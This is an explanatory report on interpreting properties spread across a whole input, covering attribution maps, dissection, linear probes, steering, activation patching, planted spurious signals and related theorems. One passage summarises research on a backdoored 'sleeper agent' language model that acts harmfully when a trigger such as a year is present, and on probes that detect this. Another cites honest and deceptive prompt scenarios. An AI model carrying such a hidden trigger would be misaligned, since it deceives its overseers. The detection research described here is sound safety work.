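# Interpreting Properties Spread Across a Whole Input

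## What a diffuse property is and how models are examined

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Researchers want to know which facts about an input a model represents, and which of those facts affect its answer. Some facts are not carried by any particular part of the input, though many interpretability methods start by looking for such a part.

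In a photograph of an elderly man walking a dog, anyone can outline the dog, and painting over that region removes the dog from the picture. No one can outline the man's age in this way, because its signs are spread across his grey hair, the lines round his eyes and his stoop. He still looks old if any one of these is covered, but a viewer shown only a patch of grey hair can't be sure that he is old.

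A *localized property* occupies an identifiable region of an image or span of text, as a dog, a wheel or a name does. A *diffuse property* belongs to a whole input, and no single region or span of words contains it by itself. Examples include a person's age, the warmth of a review and the ill intent behind a request. The difference is one of degree, since a smile is mostly in the mouth but partly in the eyes.

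*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of methods that match human concepts to a network's internals, draws a similar distinction for image models. It separates attributes of the whole sample, such as a rainy scene or the picture's contrast, from objects, their parts, and their attributes, such as material and colour. An object's attribute can also be diffuse, so this division differs from the one between diffuse and localised properties. For example, the review counts gender as an attribute of objects, but gender is not confined to one region of a face.

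A property spread over the input is also different from a representation spread over many neurons, though people call both "distributed". A neuron, or unit, is one of the numbers that a layer of the network computes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so a network may well encode something as compact as a wheel across many neurons. Conversely, one neuron could in principle fire for every blurred photograph, even though blur has no particular location in the picture.

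### Four ways to lack a place

Properties can be diffuse for different reasons, and the reason affects which tools will work. The four categories below are specific to this report, and a single property can fit several of them.

Sometimes a diffuse property is the sum of many small cues. Grey hair, lined skin and a stoop each make a person look a little older. In a letter, a formal greeting, long words and a lack of contractions each add some formality. Covering one cue lowers the total slightly, so a method that scores regions one at a time will find many small contributions and no large one.

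Sometimes any one of many parts of an input is enough to identify a property. A reader can tell that a letter is in French from any of its sentences, and can still tell after losing half the pages. Covering one sentence doesn't change the answer, so a method that measures importance by covering sentences one at a time will score every sentence near zero, even though the whole letter is in French.

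A property can also lie in a relation between parts. A witness statement contradicts itself if one sentence puts the witness at home all evening and another, two pages later, puts the witness at the cinema at eight. Neither sentence is contradictory alone. Deleting either one removes the contradiction, so a scoring method may correctly mark both sentences without showing that they cannot both be true.

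Last, a property may depend on a fact outside the input, such as what the speaker believes. "The shop shuts at six" is an honest answer if the speaker believes it, and a lie if the speaker believes that the shop shuts at eight. A lie is also a relation between a statement and a belief, so it fits two of the descriptions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses 27 scenarios of this kind, each with an honest and a deceptive version. The question and the answer are byte-for-byte identical in both versions, and only the instructions that set the scene differ. The deciding fact is therefore outside the answer but still in the text that the model receives. If the fact were neither in that text nor in anything the model learned in training, no examination of the model could recover it.

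### Methods that look for a place

An *attribution map* scores each pixel, patch or word by how much it contributed to one output of a model. Some methods compute the scores from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Others cover regions of the input and record how much the output drops. The result is usually a heat map laid over the input.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether such maps help people to understand a classifier. They showed 1,150 participants a few images with the classifier's predictions, with or without maps, then asked them to predict its output on new images without maps. On huskies and wolves, where the classifier had learned to rely on the background, the best of six methods raised accuracy by about a third over training without maps. On kit foxes and red foxes,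 none of the six helped. Colin and colleagues favour the explanation that a map shows where to look but not what in that place drives the decision. Their evidence is a correlation, in which maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. The fox result bears on diffuse properties only indirectly, because a fox's ear has a location. But if a map can be uninformative even when it highlights the right place, it is even less useful for a property that has no particular place. Heat maps can miss a background blur altogether.

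Metrics for such maps often rest on the same assumption. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) scores how well a map locates a concept by dividing the positive attribution inside the concept's marked area by the positive attribution in the whole image. This is sensible for a wheel, but if an annotator marks the whole image as "old", the ratio is 1 for every map, good or bad.

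*Dissection* looks for a place inside the model as well as in the image. It labels a model's internal units by how well the places where they fire overlap the places where a concept appears. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced the method for convolutional networks, in which each unit produces a grid of numbers, one for each location in the image. They ran a network over a large collection of labelled images and, for each unit *k*, set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of all its values exceed. The locations above the threshold form the unit's mask, M_k. The locations that annotators marked with concept *c* form the label, L_c. The score is the intersection over union, with both sums running over the images:

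IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

Suppose there are 100 images of 10,000 locations each, a million locations in all. The unit's mask then covers 5,000 of them. If dogs cover 8,000 locations and 3,000 of these lie inside the mask, the union is 5,000 + 8,000 − 3,000 = 10,000 and the score is 3,000 / 10,000 = 0.30. That would be a strong result, since Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector above 0.04, and the example units on their project page for labels such as house, dog and train score between about 0.09 and 0.29.

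Now suppose that half the photographs show old people and that the label "old" covers each of those photographs entirely, for a total of 500,000 locations. A perfect age unit would fire at 100 locations in every photograph of an old person and nowhere else. All 5,000 locations of its mask would fall inside the label, but its score would be only 5,000 / 500,000 = 0.01, well below the threshold for a detector. When a whole-image label applies to a share *p* of the images (and *p* is at least 0.005), the score cannot exceed 0.005/*p*, so no unit can count as a detector for a label that applies to more than one image in eight. A unit can still count as a detector for a rare whole-image label, such as one of the 468 kinds of scene in the image collection of Bau and colleagues, which have an average of only 38 examples each.

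Overlap is still a reasonable measure for objects such as dogs, but it is difficult to apply to a property that has no extent of its own. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compared 18 metrics for judging the labels of units. Intersection over union, which measures overlap, was among the metrics that passed its tests for missing and extra labels, while recall, a popular choice, failed.

Searching unit by unit can also miss information that is fully present in a layer but not aligned with any single unit. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of a 256-unit layer, which mixes the units together but preserves all the information in the layer. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. This shows the limit of a unit-by-unit search, and it is also evidence, as they concluded, that the network's own units are special.

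### Activations and directions

The alternative is to look for a property in the model's internal states rather than in the input. A language model first splits its text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*, each of which refines them. An *activation* is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer and one position for a given input. Image models also have activations, but their positions are patches or grid locations in the image.

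An activation of *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space, and a *direction* is a vector in that space along which researchers think a property varies. The reading of an activation *h* along a direction *v* is the dot product *h·v*, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The idea that properties correspond to directions is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues judge it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and cite cases in which models represent things along curves or across several interacting subspaces.

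Each activation has a position, but that position is a poor guide to where its evidence lies in the input. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, lets each token in a typical language model draw on all the tokens before it. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) point out in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* that the same mixing occurs in image models built on attention, so the activation at one patch may respond to pixels far away. A property spread across the input can therefore have a definite location in the activations.

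### Reading a property

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. The usual kind, logistic regression, computes a probability

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and training chooses the weights *w* and the offset *b* that best fit a set of labelled examples. The weight vector *w* is itself a direction, at right angles to the boundary between the two classes.

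A simpler recipe needs no training. The *difference of means* is the direction from the average activation of examples without the property, μ₋, to the average of examples with it, μ₊:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Suppose a toy model has two numbers per activation, and the average activation is (1, 2) for photographs of young people and (4, 6) for photographs of old people. The difference between these averages is *v* = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector in that direction is *u* = (0.6, 0.8). The young average projects to 2.2 along *u*, and the old average to 7.2. A new photograph with activation (2, 1) projects to 2.0, so it falls on the young side.

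The two methods can give different directions from the same data. Logistic regression finds a combination of numbers that separates the examples, which may include numbers that only help to cancel noise. The difference of means is the average difference between the groups, including any differences unrelated to the property.

A text has many activations per layer, but a probe has to produce one result for the whole text. *Pooling* combines activations or scores from many positions into one. Last-token pooling uses only the final position, because it can draw on everything before it. Mean pooling averages over all positions. Bajwa and Poesio score each token and then average the scores, which for a linear score gives the same result as averaging the activations first. Averaging works well for cues that add up but poorly when the evidence is in a single sentence, since one token that scores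 10 among 99 that score 0 gives a mean of only 0.1. Learned pooling sets the weight of each position during training.

Many researchers judge a probe by its *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. If three old faces score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two young faces score 0.5 and 0.2, the old face scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC needs no cut-off between "old" and "young", which makes it convenient for comparing probes whose scores run on different scales. For labelling single units, however, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* advises against relying on AUROC alone.

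A high AUROC can still mislead. If the photographs of old people in a collection are mostly old photographs, a probe that detects film grain will seem to detect age. Researchers therefore run an *out-of-distribution test*, which uses data made in a different way from the training data. Bajwa and Poesio rest their conclusions on such tests because a probe for a behaviour and a probe for something that accompanies it can both score well on held-out examples of the same kind. Barez and colleagues also recommend training the same sort of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well there, the high score is due to the probe's flexibility.

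### Changing a property

*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while it runs, and the researcher watches how the output changes:

h' = h + a·v

The number *a* sets the strength of the steering, and a negative *a* pushes the other way. In the toy model, steering the new photograph with *a* = 1 moves it from (2, 1) to (5, 5), where its reading is 7.0 and it looks much like an old face. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, so later layers receive whatever the steering added. Different methods produce directions of different lengths. Bajwa and Poesio rescale theirs so that *a* = 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour exactly to the average with it. The plain difference of means already has this length.

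*Directional ablation* removes only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. With u = v/‖v‖, the direction scaled to length one,

h' = h − (h·u)u

Arditi and colleagues proposed the technique in 2024. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes applying it at every token position and in every layer, so that later layers cannot restore what was removed in an earlier one. Ablation changes the toy photograph's activation to (0.8, −0.6), which gives a reading of exactly 0. This is below even the young average of 2.2, so it does not represent a neutral age. Ablation, like strong steering, can therefore produce an activation that few real photographs would.

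*Activation patching* avoids invented values. It replaces an activation with the one that the model computed on a different input, to test what depends on it. Lincroft and colleagues describe it with two prompts and three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and store the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and one position with the stored one from the Eiffel Tower run.

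If the third run now produces "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference in that context. If it still produces "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere. The technique has several names in the literature, including interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

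Patching works best with a *counterfactual pair*, two inputs that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the property under study. For landmarks, swapping a name is enough, but age requires a second photograph of the same man thirty years younger, in the same light and the same coat. Any other difference between the photographs is transferred by the patch too. One remedy is to swap only the part of the activation that lies along a probe's direction. Distributed alignment search instead learns which directions to swap.

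### Three questions for every case

We can ask three questions about any diffuse property, such as blur or lying: whether a probe can read it from the activations, whether changing the model's internal representation of it changes the output, and whether the model relies on that representation in ordinary use.

For some purposes, it only matters whether a property can be read from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a language model with a harmful behaviour that appears only when a trigger, such as the year 2024, is present. MacDiarmid and colleagues computed a direction from the difference between the mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", using no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. At the last token, this direction separated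 triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, which makes it an excellent alarm. However, they suggested that the two groups of activations are so far apart that many directions would separate them. If so, the result is only weak evidence of what this direction represents, and no evidence that the model uses it.

Steering and patching test whether changing a model's activations changes its output. If changing them along a direction alters the output as predicted, that direction has some causal influence. Barez and colleagues warn that a successful intervention may act on several features at once, or work through pathways that the model does not normally use for the behaviour.

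Reliance is the hardest of the three to establish. The standard test is to remove the property on ordinary inputs and see whether the model performs worse. A drop in performance is evidence of reliance if the removal did not damage anything else. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence against reliance than it seems, because the model may hold the same information in a second form that the removal left in place.

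The answers can differ. Suppose a model names the breed of the dog in the photograph. The owner's age may be readable from the model's activations because the owner is in the picture. A large enough push along the age direction may change the breed the model names, because it produces activations that no photograph would produce. But the model may still name the same breeds on ordinary photographs when the age direction is removed.

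## A background blur that heat maps miss

To test an explanation method, researchers need a model whose reasons they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made such models by planting a shortcut in the training images. They asked whether an engineer who received the finished model without knowing about the shortcut could discover it with standard tools. Heat maps had exposed some shortcuts in earlier studies, but in other studies people struggled to use them to find a model's faults.

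A *spurious signal* is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without any real connection to it, such as a hospital's initials on an X-ray. Adebayo and colleagues used three: a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a Gaussian blur over the background. Their networks estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, graded arthritis in X-rays of knees, or named the breed of a dog. Each contaminated training set paired one signal with one class only. For example, the tag appeared on the hand X-rays of children before puberty and no others.

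They then checked that each network had learned the shortcut. The *spurious score* starts from images that lack the signal and that the network does not already assign to the contaminated class *j*. The researchers add the signal to each image and count how often the network switches to *j*:

score = P(prediction with signal added = *j* | prediction without it ≠ *j*)

If a network gives 200 clean X-rays labels other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag changes 180 of those labels to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The score measures a causal effect because it comes from changing the signal and recording the output, so they knew which networks relied on the blur before they drew any maps.

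The blur is only partly a diffuse property. It covered the background, which anyone can outline, and the researchers describe their signals as "all spatially localized". They therefore had a correct map to compare each heat map with, which would not exist for a property with no specific location. The experiment tests a property that is hard to see but has a known location.

### Heat maps of the tag and the blur

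All four attribution methods in the experiment use gradients. The first uses the plain gradient, and SmoothGrad averages it over 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation traces the gradient backwards through the network and discards negative values on the way.

To compare two maps, Adebayo and colleagues used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. From this index they built three measures:

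- Known-signal detection compares a spurious network's map, on an image with the signal, with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high score is good.
- Cause for concern compares the maps of a spurious and a normal network on clean images. A high score is bad, because a user who has only clean images would notice nothing odd.
- False alarm compares the maps of the two networks on images with the signal. A high score is bad here too, because the normal network would look as suspicious as the spurious one.

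The detection scores were much lower for the blur than for the tag:

| Task | Signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Knee arthritis | Tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee arthritis | Blur | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Dog breed | Tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
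| Dog breed | Blur | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The highest blur score, 0.35, is below the lowest tag score, 0.47. But another table in the same appendix gives 0.70, 0.84, 0.49 and 0.92 for the bone-age blur, on a measure that seems to make the same comparison. Adebayo and colleagues do not explain the difference, and their conclusions match the lower figures. The size of the gap between blur and tag scores is therefore less certain than these first scores suggest.

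Even the good tag scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a bright patch over the tag does not show that the network uses the tag. In a variant of the false-alarm measure, the researchers compared the maps of normal networks with the ideal map of the tag. On dog breeds, the plain gradient scored 0.76 for networks that ignored the tag and 0.71 for networks that relied on it.

One plausible reason heat maps have trouble with blur is that blur lies in the differences between neighbouring pixels, while these maps score each pixel separately. Even a perfect map would only highlight the background, and the viewer would still have to work out that sharpness mattered there, rather than colour or content. Colin and colleagues describe this gap between "where" and "what".

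### Testing for a concept by name

Adebayo and colleagues also tried TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim and others introduced in 2018. It measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user supplies through examples:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as blurred backgrounds, and others that do not.
2. Train a linear probe to tell the two sets apart at one layer, and take its weight vector *v*.
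3. For each image of a class, compute the gradient *g* of the class score with respect to the activation, and take the dot product *g·v*. A positive value means that a small step towards the concept would raise the class score.
4. Report the share of the images for which *g·v* is positive.

Suppose *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and one image has *g* = (1, −0.5). The dot product is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is positive. If the dot product is positive for 80 of 100 images, the TCAV score is 0.8. Adebayo and colleagues trained each probe 100 times to guard against directions that arise by chance.

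This procedure doesn't require the concept to have a location, so it should suit blur. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. But it struggled to detect the blur even when they tested for it specifically. They do not establish why. The probe may have found a direction that separates blurred from sharp images but differs from the one the network used.

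TCAV also depends on the user thinking of the right concept. For bone age, the obvious concepts are the parts of the hand that a radiologist inspects, such as the wrist. TCAV's scores for these concepts did not differ detectably between normal and spurious networks. An automatic variant, ACE, cuts images into segments and treats them as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

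Influence functions, which don't use heat maps, estimate how much the network's error on one test image would change if a particular training image had been given more weight in training. When the test image contained the signal, the most influential training images for a spurious network contained it more often too. This held for all three signals, including the blur. The user still has to choose a blurred test image and notice what the most influential training images have in common.

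To see what people could do with these tools, the researchers asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one of the two groups about possible spurious signals in advance. Each participant saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or predictions alone.

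Without the warning, people gave a spurious network a median rating of 4 when they saw only its predictions and 3 when they also saw any of the explanations, which was not low enough to reject it. With the warning, the median fell to 2 for TCAV and stayed at 3 for the other two methods. People rejected the network only when they knew what to look for and had a tool that tested for it by name. Adebayo and colleagues limit this success to visible signals.

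### Information that people cannot see

A map that is useless to a person may still differ systematically between good and bad networks. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human judge with a classifier. They trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to name simple shapes, then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to predict whether a network was spurious or normal. The score is the classifier's accuracy on the remaining 30 of each kind, and guessing gives 0.5.

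One of the signals Cardozo and colleagues tested was random noise added to every pixel, which is closer to a diffuse property than a background blur is. Using Integrated Gradients maps, the classifier identified which networks relied on the noise, with an accuracy of 0.717 on flat shapes (the dSprites dataset) and 0.987 on rendered three-dimensional scenes (3dshapes). On 3dshapes, its accuracy was still 0.984 when the maps came from clean images of classes that had never been paired with the noise. The researchers saw nothing in those maps that a person could have used to identify the networks.

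So the maps do contain information about reliance on a whole-image signal. But the classifier was trained on labelled maps from networks with the same planted signal, and labelling them required advance knowledge of the signal, which Adebayo's engineer lacked. The classifier's success also doesn't show that the maps locate or describe the noise, because training on noisy images may alter a network's gradients everywhere, and a classifier can learn to recognise that change.

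Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the earlier similarity scores. In a synthetic test, maps of random noise scored 0.965 on known-signal detection, while ideal maps scored 1.000. Such scores depend heavily on the images being compared, which may explain part of the gap between tag and blur. An ideal map of a small tag is almost entirely dark, while an ideal map of a background is mostly bright. A faint, patchy heat map would therefore look more like the ideal tag map, whatever the network had learned.

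### Nine patches and three models

Better heat maps would not remove every difficulty. Suppose an image has nine patches, each either present (1) or absent (0), and all nine are present. Three models compute their outputs from these values. The first takes the mean, so each patch adds a little, just as many small cues add up to the warmth of a review. The second takes the maximum, so any one patch is enough, just as any one passage is enough to identify the language of a letter. The third multiplies the values, so the output is 1 only if every patch is present, just as a contradiction needs all its parts.

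All three models output 1 on the full image, but they respond differently to missing patches:

| Model | Drop when one patch goes | Output with one patch left | Shapley value of each patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Maximum | 0 | 1 | 1/9 |
| Product | 1 | 0 | 1/9 |

A *Shapley value* is a patch's average contribution over all possible orders of adding the patches to an empty image. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, is based on Shapley values. In the mean model, each patch adds 1/9 regardless of the order. In the maximum model, the first patch adds 1 and the rest add nothing. In the product model, only the last patch adds anything. Each patch comes first in one ninth of the orders and last in one ninth.

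Three quite different models produce the same flat map. Any method must produce this map if its scores sum to the total change in output and it gives interchangeable patches equal scores. The map correctly shows that no patch matters more than another, but it cannot show whether the patches' effects add up, whether the patches substitute for one another, or whether they work only together. Removing one patch and, in a separate test, keeping only one patch can distinguish the three models.

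### What the theorems rule out

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, studied how badly one score per feature must fail. If someone removes a set *S* of features, the scores α predict that the output will fall by the sum of the scores in *S*. The deletion error is the distance between this prediction and the real fall:

error(S) = | f(x) − f(x without S) − Σ α_i over i in S |

In the product model, removing two patches lowers the output by 1, but their Shapley values add up to only 2/9, so the error is 7/9. You et al. add up this error over all 2^d subsets of *d* features. For the 512 subsets of nine patches, the Shapley values give a total error of 255, or about 0.50 per subset. The lowest possible total is 125, or about 0.24 per subset, which comes from giving each patch a score of 1/5.

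You et al. proved that a linear program gives a lower bound on the total deletion error for a product of any number of binary features, whatever the scores. They computed the bound for 2 to 20 features, fitted an exponential curve, and conjectured but did not prove that the bound grows exponentially. The curve grows by a factor of about 1.94 per feature, while the number of subsets doubles, so the average error per subset falls slightly, from about 0.24 with nine features to 0.18 with twenty. The exponential growth comes from the number of subsets tested, while the typical error stays moderate.

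Insertion error makes the same comparison when features are added to an empty input. For a single product, this error is easy to keep small because scores of zero are wrong only for the complete set. You et al. proved a similar lower bound for the sum of two overlapping products, but again only conjectured that the bound grows exponentially. All these bounds assume exactly one score per feature and weight every subset equally, including many that don't resemble any real image.

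Scores for groups of features avoid the problem. You and colleagues proved that a polynomial with *m* terms needs at most *m* groups for zero error. The nine-patch product needs only one group, with a score of 1. This score is accurate but gives no location, because the group is the whole image. In practice, their method uses groups that each cover a fifth of the image. On a set of ImageNet photographs, it had an error rate of 26.7%, compared with 9.7% for the network it was built on.

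*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can infer about a model's response to small changes in a feature. Its main theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on a chosen baseline, such as a black image. It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

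A model with a single feature shows the problem. Let the baseline be brightness 0 and the input brightness 1. One model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 across that range. Another's rises from 0 to 1 by brightness 0.5 and then stays flat. Completeness forces a score of 1 for both, yet slightly dimming the input changes only the first model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any two kinds of local behaviour and any value of the score. A test that uses only the score therefore cannot beat guessing in the worst case:

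specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Across the models considered, the test's sensitivity is the lowest probability that it flags a model that depends on the feature, and its specificity is the lowest probability that it clears a model that doesn't.

The theorem assumes that features vary continuously, that the baseline includes values outside the small range in question, and that the possible models are flexible enough to include certain piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient if the change in the feature is small enough. Because a worst-case result doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on three image datasets. All the methods they tried performed close to guessing, but the experiments tested scores for single pixels, which people rarely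 care about.

Their remedy is to ask the model directly. If its output cannot change faster than *L* times the change in a feature, then testing *n* random values within a distance δ never raises a false alarm, and detects an effect of at least ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five tests of one feature give a 92% chance of detection. For ten features varied together, the number of tests rises to about 20,000. This favours testing one named property over searching through pixels. The spurious score tests blur by adding it to the image and recording the prediction, and researchers have since tested age similarly by editing it in photographs of faces.

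Another obstacle arises when features carry nearly the same information, as neighbouring patches of a blurred background do. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features by overall importance can then be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete all at once. A complete ranking places one feature of every pair above the other, a sense of the word unrelated to the completeness of Bilodeau and colleagues.

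The proof assumes only that, for two correlated features, some trained model relies more on the first and another relies more on the second. A stable ranking must rank the same feature higher for both models, so it is wrong about one of them. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their theorem still allows an accurate ranking for one fixed network, and it does not cover a heat map of a single image. They propose averaging importance over many retrained models and reporting ties, which seems right for two equally blurred patches.

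### Whole-image information in blank patches

The methods above assign scores to places in the image. Some networks store information about the whole image at internal positions that correspond to nothing of interest in it, so looking inside the network does not tie that information to a place. A *vision transformer* cuts an image into patches and turns each into a token. It usually adds a *class token* that corresponds to no patch, and many classifiers use this token to make their final prediction.

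Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that about 2% of the patch tokens in a large model, DINOv2, had activations roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outliers sat mostly in uniform background, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens to see what they contained:

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary token | Outlier token |
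|---|---|---|
| The token's own position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Model of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Model of car | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% |

A classifier can therefore identify the aircraft much better from an outlier token in a patch of empty sky than from an ordinary patch token, although the outlier retains less information about its position in the image. The advantage varies a good deal between tasks and is small on ImageNet. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. When they trained models with a few extra blank tokens, called *registers*, the outliers disappeared from the patches.

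Probes alone cannot show that a model depends on these tokens, so Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) intervened on them in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*. In OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, they traced the outliers to about ten neurons. By copying each neuron's highest activation to a chosen position and setting the neuron to zero elsewhere, they could move the outliers to any patch, or arrange them in the shape of a heart. The model's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3% when they moved the outliers out of the image into an added token, but fell by about 20% when they set the neurons to zero without moving the outliers.

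The model thus needs the outliers somewhere, but their position in the image hardly affects classification. A common kind of heat map shows how much the class token attends to each patch. The outliers attract much of that attention, so the map can be brightest over blank background that has no bearing on the answer. Jiang and colleagues obtained much cleaner maps by moving the outliers out of the image.

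If the class token draws on registers as well as patches, even a cleaner map over the patches leaves out part of what shaped the answer. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) raises this concern and notes that whole-image information could become harder to trace back to particular patches. Registers and outlier patches also seem to hold different kinds of information. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), registers matched high-level visual concepts more closely, while outlier patches were more often associated with structure and texture. A probe for a property like blur may therefore do better at an outlier patch than at a register, though these experiments did not test blur.

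## Perceived age in photographs of faces

If a network sorts faces into old and young and a heat map of its decision is brightest around the eyes, the network could be responding to glasses, wrinkles or the shape of the eyelids. The heat map cannot show which, but editing the photograph can separate these possibilities. If adding glasses to a face, and changing nothing else, raises its score for "old", the network is responding to the glasses.

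Researchers call such an edited copy a *counterfactual explanation*. It is difficult to find out which edits are worth trying and to make sure that each edit changes only one thing. The property here is perceived age, or how old a person looks, which can differ from the person's real age.

### A generator trained with the classifier

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) used an image generator to find the edits. Its system, StylEx, is a modified *generative adversarial network*, in which a generator learns to produce images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. StylEx is based on StyleGAN2, which controls each image through a long list of numbers called *style coordinates*. Earlier work had found that single coordinates often control single visible features.

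An ordinary generator may leave out details that matter to a particular classifier. Lang and colleagues therefore brought an already trained classifier into the generator's training:

1. An encoder compresses a photograph *x* into a list of numbers.
2. The system appends the classifier's output for *x* to this list and converts the result into style coordinates.
3. The generator builds a copy, *x'*, from the style coordinates.
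4. Training penalises the copy if it looks unlike the original, if the discriminator can recognise it as artificial, or if the classifier's output for it differs from the output for the original.

The last of these penalties is the *classifier loss*. If *p* is the classifier's probability for each class on the original and *p'* its probability on the copy, then

classifier loss = Σ p' log(p'/p), summed over the classes.

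The loss is zero when the two outputs agree. If the classifier gives the original a 0.9 probability of being old and the copy only 0.6, the loss is 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. The generator can reduce the loss only by restoring whatever the classifier relied on.

A search procedure called AttFind then looks for the coordinates that affect the classifier. To find what makes a face look old to the classifier, it starts with photographs that the classifier labels young:

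1. Shift one style coordinate of one photograph up or down, generate the new image and record the change in the score for "old". Repeat for every coordinate and every photograph.
2. Average the changes over the photographs, and discard any coordinate for which shifts in both directions raise the score.
3. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
4. Set aside the photographs on which this change had a large effect, and repeat the search on the rest.

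Setting photographs aside lets the search find features that matter for other faces. For example, adding glasses has little effect on a photograph of someone who already wears them.

Lang and colleagues then measured how often changes to at most ten coordinates reversed the classifier's decision on 1,000 random images. They compared StylEx with two alternatives that used an ordinary StyleGAN2. One chose the coordinates whose values differed most between the classes, and the other used AttFind to choose coordinates.

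| Classifier | Ordinary generator, coordinates that differ between classes | Ordinary generator, AttFind | StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Eye disease in retinal images | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |

For age, almost all of the improvement came from choosing coordinates by their effect on the classifier. Training the generator with the classifier added less than one percentage point. That training mattered far more for leaves and retinas, where the signs of disease are subtle and localized, so an ordinary generator is more likely to miss them. The gap between 16.9% and 93.0% also shows that a coordinate's correlation with age can be a poor guide to whether the classifier uses it. Many coordinates differ between old and young faces, but changing them rarely changes the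 classifier's decision.

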